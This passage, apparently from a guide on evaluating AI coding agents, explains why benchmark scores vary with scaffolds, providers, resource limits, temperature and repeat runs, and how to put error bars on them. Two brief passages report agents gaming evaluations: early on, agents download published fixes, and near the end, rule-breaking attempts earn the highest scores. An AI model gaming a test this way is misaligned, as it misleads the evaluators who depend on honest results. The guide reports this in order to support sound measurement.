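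A missing or unfamiliar tool usually lowers a score. Brand and Denain saw some models fail tasks because they could not call the tools correctly. The format of a tool's description can also cause failures. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM-Based Agent Evaluation*, mention a type of tool parameter that OpenAI's interface rejects and Gemini's accepts. Strong models can often work around a missing tool, though. When Liu and Han removed either the file-editing tools or the shell from Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual result on the 45 hard tasks. Internet access can raise a score by letting agents find the published fix. Liu and Han threw out their early runs because DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded it in 71% of their attempts.

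### Reasoning effort and limits

More reasoning effort generally raises a score, but there are exceptions. Liu and Han switched off the reasoning that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B writes before it answers. Its score on the hard tasks fell by 11 points with mini-SWE-agent but rose by 2 to 3 points, or only one or two tasks, with the other two scaffolds. Li and colleagues warn that "high" effort may not mean the same amount of reasoning in every scaffold. Evaluators also need to check that the setting has taken effect. In one of Epoch AI's tests, the effort setting never reached the model, so the model performed equally well at "low", "medium" and "high".

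Tight token limits lower scores by cutting off work. This probably explains part of OpenCode's poor result with Qwen3.8-27B. When a response hit the length limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. Of the 34 OpenCode attempts that ended this way, 33 failed. Liu and Han then reran the 73 tasks where a response had hit the limit in any OpenCode attempt, twice with the lower limit and twice with a higher one. Successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts with the higher limit, which fits the explanation but falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.076).

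A tight time limit also lowers scores, but only if the agent would have succeeded with more time. When Liu and Han gave OpenCode the same long limit as Claude Code on the hard tasks, it no longer timed out, but the number of successes changed by only one. A looser limit makes no difference beyond some point. Terminal-Bench now allows eight hours per task, which leading models rarely or never use up.

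### Tasks, versions and graders

Dropping tasks raises the score if they are harder than average and lowers it if they are easier. In Liu and Han's data, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with Claude Code solved about half of the 45 hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks and 83% of the rest, so leaving out the hard ones would raise its overall score by about 3 points. Small exclusions usually matter less. On its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI estimates that dropping the 16 tasks it can't run reliably would change GPT-5 Mini's score from 59.9% to 59.8%. The difference would be at most 3.2 points, for a model that solved none of those 16 tasks and all of the rest.

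New versions of a benchmark can shift scores much further. Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 of its 89 tasks between versions 2.0 and 2.1, including some tasks whose instructions didn't match their tests. Most agents then scored higher, and Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained the most, at 12.1%. A single revision can also both raise and lower scores. Version 4.0 removed two tasks that all the latest models always solved, which lowers scores, and two that models refused to attempt, which raises them.

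A new grader raises scores if it accepts correct work that the old one rejected, and lowers them if it closes a loophole. Swapping the language model that grades the work, or the one that plays the customer in a customer-service test, can also have a sizeable effect, according to Epoch AI. A changed grader is easier to deal with than a changed task, because an evaluator who has kept the agent's work can regrade it without running the agent again. Since version 4.0, Terminal-Bench has used its version numbers to mark this distinction. A change in the first number means old results need a new run, a change in the second means they need regrading, and a change in the third means they remain valid.

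### The provider

The company that hosts the model matters most for open models, which many companies offer. Epoch AI ran several of them on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, changing only the provider and averaging four runs. Every model's score varied with the provider. Some providers rejected requests because of rate limits, returned empty or incomplete responses, or cut responses off before the maximum length they advertised, all of which lower scores. Providers had more trouble with newer models, and served the recent GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. An evaluator who gets a surprisingly low score for a newly released open model should therefore suspect the provider early.

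Epoch AI retried each failed question up to three times and marked it wrong if it still failed. This exaggerates the effect, because Epoch AI normally reruns errors before it reports a score. The effect could still be larger for agents than on GPQA Diamond, since an agent may call the model a hundred times in one attempt. If one call in a hundred fails and the scaffold doesn't retry, 63% of such attempts will contain at least one failure.

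The interface an evaluator uses to reach the model can affect the score, even with a single provider. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark, between its own interface and the generic one that most providers support. Content filters can also affect scores. Zhu and colleagues describe prompts that run normally through OpenAI's own service but are blocked by a filter on Microsoft's Azure, which makes it look as if the agent failed.

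### The machine

An agent's work, unlike a chatbot's answer to a question, depends on how much memory the evaluator's computer has, because the agent installs software and runs programs on that machine. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a February 2026 experiment that measured this effect. Anthropic's engineers ran it after noticing that their Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in their own infrastructure.

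The cause was how Anthropic enforced the benchmark's recommended memory and processor limits. Each task runs in a container, an isolated environment with two memory settings: the amount the system guarantees and the amount at which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the recommended value, so a brief spike in memory use could end an attempt. The leaderboard's provider tolerated such spikes.

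The engineers then ran the benchmark at six resource levels, from the strict limits to no limits. They kept the Claude model, the scaffold and the tasks the same.

| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| Strict limits (1×) | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended amount (3×) | 2.1% | No significant change (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

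Up to about three times the recommended amount, the extra resources prevented crashes but hardly affected the score, because most of the crashing attempts would have failed anyway. Above that level, infrastructure errors fell by only another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4, because the agent began to solve tasks in ways that the tighter limits had ruled out. On one task that involves fitting a statistical model, some models start by installing a large set of data-science packages, and with tight limits the container runs out of memory before they write any code. Other models write the mathematics themselves and need far less memory. Raising the limits therefore shifts the advantage from economical agents to agents that make good use of extra resources.

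The threshold of three times applies to Terminal-Bench 2.0 and may differ for other benchmarks. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic found an effect in the same direction in several Claude models but did not rigorously test other developers' models. It recommends being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points until the setups are documented and matched. Resource limits alone are therefore unlikely to explain a score 20 points from the expected one, unless the harness is killing many attempts.

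### What published reports leave out

An evaluator has to know what these settings were to match them. Moghadasi and Ghaderi tried to find out why SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points between two reports. They spent an afternoon on the reports and the benchmark's code and still couldn't decide which score to cite. This led them to the audit in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026).

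They scored eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks and four that introduced static ones, in which a model answers questions or writes short programs. Each paper received a mark of 0, 0.5 or 1 for how fully it disclosed each of four things: the benchmark's version and task set, the model settings, the cost, and the kinds of failure. The agent papers received a fifth mark for the scaffold and its environment. The average mark was 0.38 for the agent papers and 0.66 for the static ones. None of the eight agent papers gave the cost of its runs, and none identified the software environment precisely enough for a reader to recreate it.

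The fifth mark doesn't pull down the agent papers' average, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest it does. By their own figures, the average would be 0.36 without it. The gap comes from the other marks, mainly cost and the identity of the benchmark. On model settings, the agent papers did slightly better than the static ones. The audit is small, one person scored all the papers in a single pass, and most of the papers are several years old. It covers the papers that introduced the benchmarks, so it doesn't show how well developers document the scores they publish today.

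Epoch AI's page on SWE-bench Verified describes the prompt, tools, token limits, excluded tasks and software environment, and lists each change with its date. The list shows that scores rose significantly in February 2026 because Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits. Without it, a reader comparing a January score with a March score could mistake the effect of the upgrade for progress in the models.

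### The reference run

When the published details are incomplete, an evaluator can test the whole setup at once by running a model whose score is already known and comparing the results. This kind of comparison revealed Anthropic's memory problem. Epoch AI also tries to reproduce known scores when it tests open models through outside providers, and says this laborious work is one of the main reasons such evaluations take so long.

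For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) wanted to compare models by running them with Terminus-2, which gives the agent only a command line. To check its setup, CAIS compared its results with the developers' published scores and also ran OpenAI's models with Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent.

| Model | Developer's published score | Terminus-2 | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
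| GPT-5.4 | 57.7 | 50.5 | 54.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4 | 38.3 | 50.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.4 | 37.4 | 52.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4 | 56.7 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.6 | 51.4 | – |

Suppose GPT-5.4 mini were a new model with an expected score of about 54. With Terminus-2 it scores 38, which is 16 points below the expected score. An evaluator's conclusion would depend on which of the other models they used for the reference run.

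If GPT-5.4 nano, run as a reference model in the same setup, also scores 15 points below its known score, the setup is the likely cause. The right response is to change the setup until the reference model reaches its known score, and then to run the new model again. Adding 15 points to the new model's score is risky because the same fault can affect two models by different amounts. A fault that makes a third of the tasks impossible would lower a score of 90 by about 30 points, but a score of 30 by only 10.

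If they used GPT-5.4 as the reference model, it would score 7 points too low. With Codex, GPT-5.4 mini scores 50.7, so the change of scaffold recovers 12 of its 16 missing points. Blaming the setup for only 7 points and the new model for the other 9 would therefore be wrong, because the original scaffold lowered the smaller model's score more. If the reference model's shortfall differs from the new model's, it is still evidence of a problem in the setup, but it doesn't show how much of the surprise the problem explains. The reference model might also score above its known result, as Claude Opus 4.6 does here. The setup would then suit that model better than the setup used for its published score, and the new model's low score would be even harder to explain.

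If the evaluator used Claude Opus 4.5, its score would be within 0.2 points of the published one. The evaluator might then rule out a problem with the harness and decide that GPT-5.4 mini is weak, which the Codex results again contradict.

### Why a match is not enough

A matching reference run shows that the harness works for a model that behaves like the reference model, but it can miss faults that only a different way of working would expose. Li and colleagues found several scaffold rules that affect some models much more than others. For example, OpenHands stops an attempt when the agent repeats the same failing action several times. This rule ended 55 attempts, and in 48 of them Kimi K3 had kept sending an edit command without the text to insert. A reference model that writes its edit commands correctly would never trigger this rule.

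The PI scaffold lets a command run forever unless the agent sets a time limit. In 34 attempts, the agent got stuck on a final command that never finished. GPT-6 Astra sets its own limits on most commands, so the problem could easily go unnoticed in a reference run with that model. PI also ends the attempt when a response hits the length limit, while another scaffold, openJiuwen, prompts the model to continue. In openJiuwen, 100 attempts continued after hitting the limit, and 48 of them earned at least some credit. An evaluator would not see this difference between the scaffolds with a reference model that writes short responses.

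The best reference model is therefore one that uses tools and finishes tasks in much the same way as the new model, which often means a sibling from the same developer. A second one from another developer helps to separate a general fault from a poor fit with one family. The evaluator should also compare how the attempts ended. If a quarter of the new model's attempts stopped at a length limit that the reference model never reached, the match says nothing about the effect of that limit. (Some faults in grading also appear with only one scaffold, and a reference run in a different scaffold will miss those too.)

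Even a clear mismatch doesn't prove something is broken. Terminus-2 may have worked as intended in the CAIS tests and still suited OpenAI's models less well than Codex did. Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold good enough for comparing models, but recommends leading products such as Claude Code for measuring the most a model can do. For GPT-5.4 mini, 38.3 and 50.7 can both be correct scores, provided each is compared with scores from the same setup.

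## How much does a score change when the same test is run again?

Running the same agent twice on the same tasks with the same setup will usually give two different scores. The run-to-run standard deviation is about 1 to 2 points on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, but it can be as high as 9 points on a benchmark with 30 tasks. Chance could just about explain a score 20 points from the expected one on the 30-task benchmark, but not on SWE-bench Verified.

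### Where the randomness comes from

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each position it gives every possible token a raw score. The software turns these scores into probabilities and draws one token at random:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}.$$

Here $z_i$ is the raw score of token *i*, $p_i$ is its probability, and $\tau$ is the temperature. A low temperature makes the most likely tokens even more likely. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

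Greedy decoding (temperature 0) should produce the same text every time, but on a hosted model it often doesn't. Computers round numbers as they add them, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example in which a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0 but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which the chip adds the numbers for each request. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which an evaluator can't control. Thinking Machines Lab considers this the main reason hosted models give different answers at temperature 0.

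The rounding differences are tiny, so they matter only when two tokens are almost tied. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show a model choosing "know" over "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, and "have" over "know" by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. They tested four small models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the standard deviation of its scores was 9.15 points on AIME'24, which has 30 competition problems, and 1.04 points on MATH500, which has 500 problems. The variation on AIME'24 disappeared when they used 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which confirms that rounding caused it.

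Agents add other sources of randomness, including their tools. A command that takes 29 seconds on a quiet machine and 31 on a busy one will sometimes miss a 30-second limit. *ContractBench* (2026) removes this effect with a simulated clock. It also fixes the environment's other random elements and sets the temperature to 0. Runs still differed, mostly on eight of the 33 tasks. On these tasks the agent has to act before something expires or stay under a request limit, so a small change in its plan can decide the outcome.

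In some benchmarks, a second language model plays a customer or a colleague. Its messages vary from run to run, so the agent does not always get the same request. When a language model grades the work, its verdicts can vary too. *MARO* (2026) cites evidence that model graders can change their verdicts between identical calls at temperature 0, and *MemCode* (2026) attributes some of the variation in its own scores to borderline answers. An evaluator can measure the grader's variation separately by having it mark the same transcripts several times.

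### Why a seed does not make a hosted agent repeatable

With the same seed, the software makes the same random draws, so the model produces the same text if its probabilities are also the same. But if rounding shifts the probabilities slightly, a draw that barely selected one token may select a different one, and the model then continues from different text. The seed doesn't affect rounding, tool timing, or changes the provider makes to its servers.

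Providers don't guarantee identical output from repeated runs. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* describes the seed setting as a "best effort". OpenAI also supplies a code, the system fingerprint, that changes when it reconfigures its servers. Microsoft's *Reproducible output* warns that responses can vary even when the seed and fingerprint match.

With some newer models, the evaluator can't choose these settings. According to the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, Claude Sonnet 5 no longer supports a temperature setting, and OpenRouter ignores the setting if someone sends it. An evaluator could therefore request temperature 0, get no error, and report a setting that never took effect. A "seed" column in a table of results can mislead in a similar way. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la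 Rubia and Pafka, 2026) describes experiments in which the seed number only labels each repeat and no part of the code reads it.

A model run on one's own server can be made to repeat its output exactly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) presents a deterministic mode for SGLang, a program for running open models. This mode adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. In one test with the small model Qwen3-8B, 50 trials of a prompt produced up to 18 different outputs in the normal mode and only one in the deterministic mode. With a seed for each request, outputs also repeat above temperature 0. The deterministic mode was about 34% slower on average, and it doesn't make the agent's tools return the same results each time.

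Exact repeats help an engineer trace a bug, but they have limited value for checking a surprising score. If the first run was lucky, an exact repeat reproduces the same luck, so ten such runs contain no more information about the agent's average than one. To see how much luck contributed, the evaluator needs runs that can vary.

### Ten runs of SWE-bench Verified

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports the most thorough measurement for agents. It covers three open models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (Qwen3-32B trained further for coding) and the larger Devstral-2. Each model ran with two scaffolds, the minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym, at both the model's recommended temperature and 0. Each of the 12 configurations ran ten times on 500 tasks, producing 60,000 transcripts with 1.88 million tool calls.

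The table gives the average score in percent and the run-to-run standard deviation in points.

| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
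| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points. The gap between the best and worst of ten runs was 2.2 points for the steadiest configuration and 6.0 for the least steady. If a new agent scores 33% in a single run and an older agent scored 31%, the difference could easily be random variation between runs.

Temperature 0 (greedy decoding) did not reduce the variation. The standard deviation was higher at temperature 0 in four of the six pairs and the same in the other two. A standard deviation estimated from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter, so no single increase is strong evidence, but the table gives no evidence that temperature 0 makes an agent's score steadier.

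Lowering the temperature from the recommended setting to 0 cut DeepSWE-preview's score from 31.4% to 20.4% with nano-agent and from 34.4% to 19.2% with R2E-Gym, while the other two models' scores moved by less than 2 points. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random exploration helps DeepSWE-preview solve problems. An evaluator who sets the temperature to 0 to make results repeatable, then compares the score with one from the recommended temperature, may create an 11-point gap without making the results any more stable.

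Two runs of the same test diverge early. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the median position of the first differing token was 5 at the recommended temperature and 56 at temperature 0. Setting the temperature to 0 delays the split, but an agent's transcript is long enough for the runs to drift apart anyway.

In one example, the task was to add a new method to a class called Paginator in Django, a web framework. Two runs of Qwen3-32B with nano-agent at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens. At token 94, the model wrote in one run that it would search for the Paginator class, and in the other that it would check the Django source code. In the first run, the agent then guessed which file to search and found the right one, but inserted the method in the wrong place and broke the file's syntax. In the second, it searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.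 The different wording led directly to the different first searches, but it may not have decided the outcome by itself, since both runs had many later chances to go right or wrong.

### Repeat runs on other tasks

Scores on individual tasks vary much more than whole-benchmark scores. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) tested a coding agent on four scientific tasks, such as predicting how RNA molecules fold, that require finding and running a published specialist model. Each task was run five times in each of 432 configurations, which differed in the information in the prompt, the use of reasoning, the instructions to check the answer, the time limit and the model's size.

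In 42% of cases, the agent finished in some of the five runs but not in others. The share ranged from 18% on a set of astronomy questions to 72% on RNA folding. The time limits of 5, 10 or 20 minutes probably contributed, because an agent that takes a slightly longer route may run out of time. But scores also varied among runs that finished and did clearly better than a trivial answer. On the three tasks where the specialist was stronger than the agent's own model, differences between configurations explained 46.1% of the variance in these scores, and differences between repeat runs of the same configuration explained the other 53.9%. That second share is large, given that some agents had a full recipe for the task and others had no help.

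Wiedmann and colleagues' results are compatible with the reliability coefficients above 0.93 that Hardy and colleagues found for fixed pairs of model and scaffold. Wiedmann and colleagues looked at single attempts at single tasks, while the coefficients describe scores averaged over whole benchmarks, where good and bad luck on different tasks largely cancel out.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka studied one task more closely. An agent receives a program that predicts which flights will leave late and has to improve it. The score, called AUC, is the probability that the improved program ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a punctual one. They tested three agents with two models each and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. Leaving out attempts that broke the rules, the averages of the best and worst pairings differed by 0.0095, while the typical standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107.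 This variation was large given that the agents improved on the original program by only about 0.026 on average. Almost all of it came from differences in the quality of the programs the agents wrote. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka retrained some of the finished programs from scratch, the scores changed by no more than about 0.0002.

### Why small benchmarks vary more

If an agent solves task *i* with probability $p_i$, the result of one attempt has variance $p_i(1-p_i)$. This is zero for a task that the agent always or never solves, and greatest when the chance of success is one half. If luck on one task is independent of luck on the others, the run-to-run standard deviation of the whole score, in points, is

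$$\text{SD}=\frac{100}{T}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{T}p_i(1-p_i)}=100\sqrt{\frac{\text{pass@1}-\text{pass}^{\wedge}2}{T}},$$

where *T* is the number of tasks. The second form is convenient because an evaluator can estimate it from as few as two attempts per task. Pass^2, the probability that two attempts at a task both succeed, is the average of $p_i^2$, so subtracting it from pass@1 leaves the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$.

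If an agent has a 50% chance of passing each task, the standard deviation of its score is 2.2 points for 500 tasks, 5.0 for 100 and 9.1 for 30, which are the highest values the formula allows. Yuan and colleagues measured 9.15 points on AIME'24, about what one would expect if the small model had a 50% chance of solving each of the 30 problems. Scores on real benchmarks usually vary less, because many tasks are ones that a given agent nearly always passes or nearly always fails. DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym would have a standard deviation of 2.1 points if all 500 tasks were equally hard for it, but the measured value was 1.5. The scores of very strong agents can vary even less. For an agent that solves 95% of SWE-bench Verified, the maximum standard deviation is 1 point.

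Scores on question-answering benchmarks also vary more when there are fewer questions. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic language models, describes three runs of each benchmark with different seeds. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than a point, but on a benchmark with 100 questions the standard deviation averaged 3.1 points. Six runs of the memory system in *MemCode* on 1,540 questions all scored within 0.84 points of each other.

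If repeat runs differ by much more than the formula predicts, luck on separate tasks is probably not the cause. Something may have affected many tasks at once, such as an overloaded provider or a new version of the model served under the same name.

A steady overall score can also hide an unsteady pass rate. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) reports five runs of an agent based on GLM-5.1 on 16 programming scenarios, each with a relaxed simulated user and an irritable one. Of the 32 combinations, the agent passed the formal checks every time on 15, never on one, and in only some runs on the other 16. Yet the benchmark's quality index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 100. The index averages the pass rate with five marks from a model judge. Those marks varied less, and the formal checks alone accounted for 60.5% of the variance in the index. The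 formula, applied to the published counts, gives a standard deviation of about 6 points for the pass rate. An evaluator who used 0.94 instead would often mistake normal variation in the pass rate for a surprising result.

### Why long tasks vary more

A long task gives an agent more chances to fail. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a task that has 12 checkpoints. If the agent passes each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, its probability of completing the whole task is 0.95¹², or about 54%. On a benchmark of 100 such tasks, the standard deviation of the score across repeat runs would be 5.0 points, compared with 2.2 if each task had a single checkpoint.

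The effect reverses when tasks become so long that the agent almost never finishes. With 60 checkpoints, the probability of success drops to 5%, and the standard deviation falls back to 2.1 points. SaaS-Bench is in this range, so its strict score has little room to change between runs. Its 106 tasks involve business software such as accounting and customer records, most take more than 100 steps, and the best agents fully complete only 3.8% of them.

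The partial scores, which give credit for each checkpoint, vary more. For the four models that had three attempts at each task, the average of the best partial score on each task was about 8 points higher than the average for a single attempt. One reason is that checkpoints are not fully independent. In one task, an agent created a customer record for a person instead of a company and lost 10 of the 33 available points because later checks looked for the company. An attempt that avoided this early error could have earned all of those points.

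### What repeated attempts reveal

Pass^k, which requires all *k* attempts to succeed, and pass@k, which requires only one success, describe the two extremes of this variation. With $n_i$ attempts and $c_i$ successes on task *i*, the estimate of pass@k is

$$\text{pass@}k=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left[1-\binom{n_i-c_i}{k}\Big/\binom{n_i}{k}\right].$$

The fraction inside the brackets is the share of possible groups of *k* attempts that contain no success. Suppose an agent solves a task in three of ten attempts, so pass@1 is 30%. Of the 252 possible groups of five attempts, 21 contain no success, so pass@5 is 92%. No group contains five successes, so pass^5 is 0.

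The figures below are percentages, measured at the recommended temperature for the two agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested. The GLM-5.1 figures are calculated from the counts in AgentLens.

| Agent | pass^5 | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym | 15.5 | 34.4 | 52.9 |
| Devstral-2 with nano-agent | 49.1 | 63.5 | 76.2 |
| GLM-5.1 on AgentLens | 46.9 | 72.5 | 96.9 |

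A wide gap between pass^5 and pass@5 means that the agent solves many tasks only some of the time. Suppose an evaluator expected a score of 60% and got 40%. If the agent solves 10% of tasks in all five runs (pass^5) and 75% in at least one (pass@5), it can do most of the tasks, but not reliably. The evaluator can then compare a successful and a failed transcript of the same task to see where they first differ. The cause may lie outside the agent, since a tool that times out at random also produces mixed results. If pass^5 is 38% and pass@5 is 42%, the agent fails nearly the same tasks every time. Bad luck then probably doesn't explain the low score, and the evaluator should look for a real weakness or a permanent fault, such as a missing tool.

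The overall score can be stable even when the gap is wide. DeepSWE-preview has a 37-point gap, but its score had a standard deviation of 1.5 because luck averages out over 500 tasks. The 50-point gap for GLM-5.1 matters more because AgentLens averages over only 32 combinations of scenario and user.

Checking which measure each score uses can also reveal a mislabelled comparison. If a developer reported the best of five attempts per task and an evaluator reran the test with one attempt per task, DeepSWE-preview would seem to have lost 18 points. Choosing the best attempt can also favour an invalid one when the grader can be fooled or the agent can gain by breaking the rules. In the flight experiment, 10 of the 312 attempts used data in ways that the task forbade, and those 10 included the seven highest scores.

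## How many repeat runs does it take to rule out chance?

One fresh run is often enough to rule out chance when a score is 15 points outside its expected range, but confirming a one-point difference between two agents can take dozens of runs of each. The number of runs needed depends on the size of the difference, the run-to-run standard deviation, and whether the evaluator is making a claim about the tasks in the benchmark or about tasks of that kind in general.

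### These tasks, or tasks like these?

For one run on a fixed set of *T* tasks, the variance of the score is the square of the run-to-run standard deviation. With scores from 0 to 1, it is the sum of $p_i(1-p_i)$ divided by $T^2$, where $p_i$ is the agent's chance of solving task *i*. Averaging *n* runs divides it by *n* as well:

$$\text{Var}_{\text{these tasks}}=\frac{1}{nT^2}\sum_{i=1}^{T}p_i(1-p_i).$$

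With enough runs, an evaluator can make this as small as they like.

Now treat the *T* tasks as a random sample from a large pool of similar tasks. Another sample might have been easier or harder, and rerunning the same tasks does nothing about that. Each task's average result over *n* runs varies for two reasons: $p$ differs between tasks, and the attempts involve luck. The variance of the score is therefore

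$$\text{Var}_{\text{tasks like these}}=\frac{1}{T}\left[\text{Var}(p)+\frac{\overline{p(1-p)}}{n}\right],$$

where the bar means an average over tasks. Extra runs shrink only the second term.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) introduced this split to the evaluation of language models. In the paper's example, a task's chance of success is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so Var(*p*) is 1/12 and the average of $p(1-p)$ is 1/6. Two runs reduce the total variance by a third and four runs by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds.

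### Four fresh runs of the invented benchmark

In the invented example, a new model scored 31 on benchmark B, where older models' results predicted 46 to 54. The evaluator runs all 100 tasks four more times and gets 31, 38, 33 and 36, an average of 34.5.

To put an error bar on that average, the evaluator needs the mean of $p(1-p)$, which is pass@1 minus pass^2. If this is 0.11, one run has a standard deviation of 3.3 points, and the average of four runs has a standard error of half that, about 1.7 points. The bottom of the predicted range, 46, is nearly seven standard errors above 34.5, so an unlucky first run can't explain the low score.

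The four runs can't show whether the expected range was right. A score of 34.5 is just inside the more realistic 80% range of 34 to 66.

The evaluator could instead have calculated the standard deviation from the four totals. The result, 3.1, is close to 3.3 here, but an estimate from four totals is typically off by about 40%. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) simulated five runs of 100 coin-flip tasks. The variance estimate from the run totals was about 500 times as variable as the task-by-task estimate. The task-by-task method's advantage is smaller, but still large, for tasks that the agent nearly always passes or fails. The totals are still useful for detecting faults that affect a whole run, which the task-by-task method would miss.

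A claim about similar tasks in general needs a wider error bar. With an average score of 34.5%, Var(*p*) is about 0.116, because Var(*p*) and the average of $p(1-p)$ add up to 0.345 × 0.655.

| Runs | Standard error for these 100 tasks | Standard error for tasks like these |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 3.5 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 3.4 |

A 95% error bar extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. After four runs, it goes from about 31 to 38 for these 100 tasks and from 27 to 42 for tasks like them.

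### Which error bar answers which question

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) calls performance on the benchmark's own questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Its analysis of 22 models shows that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual error bar, which comes from the spread of results across questions, is right for generalized accuracy and too wide for benchmark accuracy.

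The narrower error bar is usually the right one for checking a surprising score. The older models that set the expected range were run on the same 100 tasks, so an unusually hard selection would have lowered their scores too. The wider error bar applies if the evaluator wants to claim that the new model is bad at this kind of work. Wang argues that evaluators usually care about the underlying ability, and criticises the Terminal-Bench paper for confidence intervals that cover only the variation between runs. That criticism is fair if readers treat the scores as a measure of general command-line skill.

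*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues) gives a standard error formula that treats every attempt as an independent observation, so four runs of 100 tasks count as 400 observations. Miller warns against this common mistake because attempts at the same task are related. In the invented example, the formula gives a standard error of 2.4 points. This is too large for the agent's average score on these particular tasks, where the standard error should be 1.7 points, and too small for its average score on similar tasks, where it should be 3.8.

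Elsewhere in the same paper, Mustahsan and colleagues split the variance correctly and measure how much comes from the agent's inconsistency. They made 64 attempts at each question of GAIA, a test of general assistants. For GPT-4o with web search on the 26 hardest questions, differences between attempts at the same question accounted for about 70% of the variance. For GPT-5 with web search on the two easier levels, they accounted for only about a quarter. Repeat runs can remove only this part of the variance, so for a general claim they would have helped far more with GPT-4o's score.

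Lowering the temperature is not a substitute for more runs, even where it makes an agent more consistent. In Miller's example, a model's chances of answering a set of true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, the model always gives its likelier answer, so each chance becomes 0 or 1. The variance between attempts disappears, but the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and rerunning the questions cannot reduce it.

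### Small benchmarks and related tasks

Miller's error bars rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested this approximation on small benchmarks by simulating results for models whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. With fewer questions, they contained it less often. If the agent passes every task or fails every task, the formula gives an error bar of zero width.

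For a single run, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat{p}+\dfrac{z^2}{2T}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{T}+\dfrac{z^2}{4T^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{T}}.$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the share of tasks passed and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For an agent that passes all of 20 tasks, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. For an agent that passes 31 of 100, it runs from 23% to 41%, while the usual formula gives 22% to 40%. The choice of formula therefore matters mainly for very small benchmarks and for scores near 0% or 100%.

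Tasks that come from the same source need another correction, because 100 variations on ten problems contain less information than 100 separate problems. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this by repeatedly drawing 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems generated from templates. For one small model, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 when they came from ten. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the score for the full set only 51% of the time.

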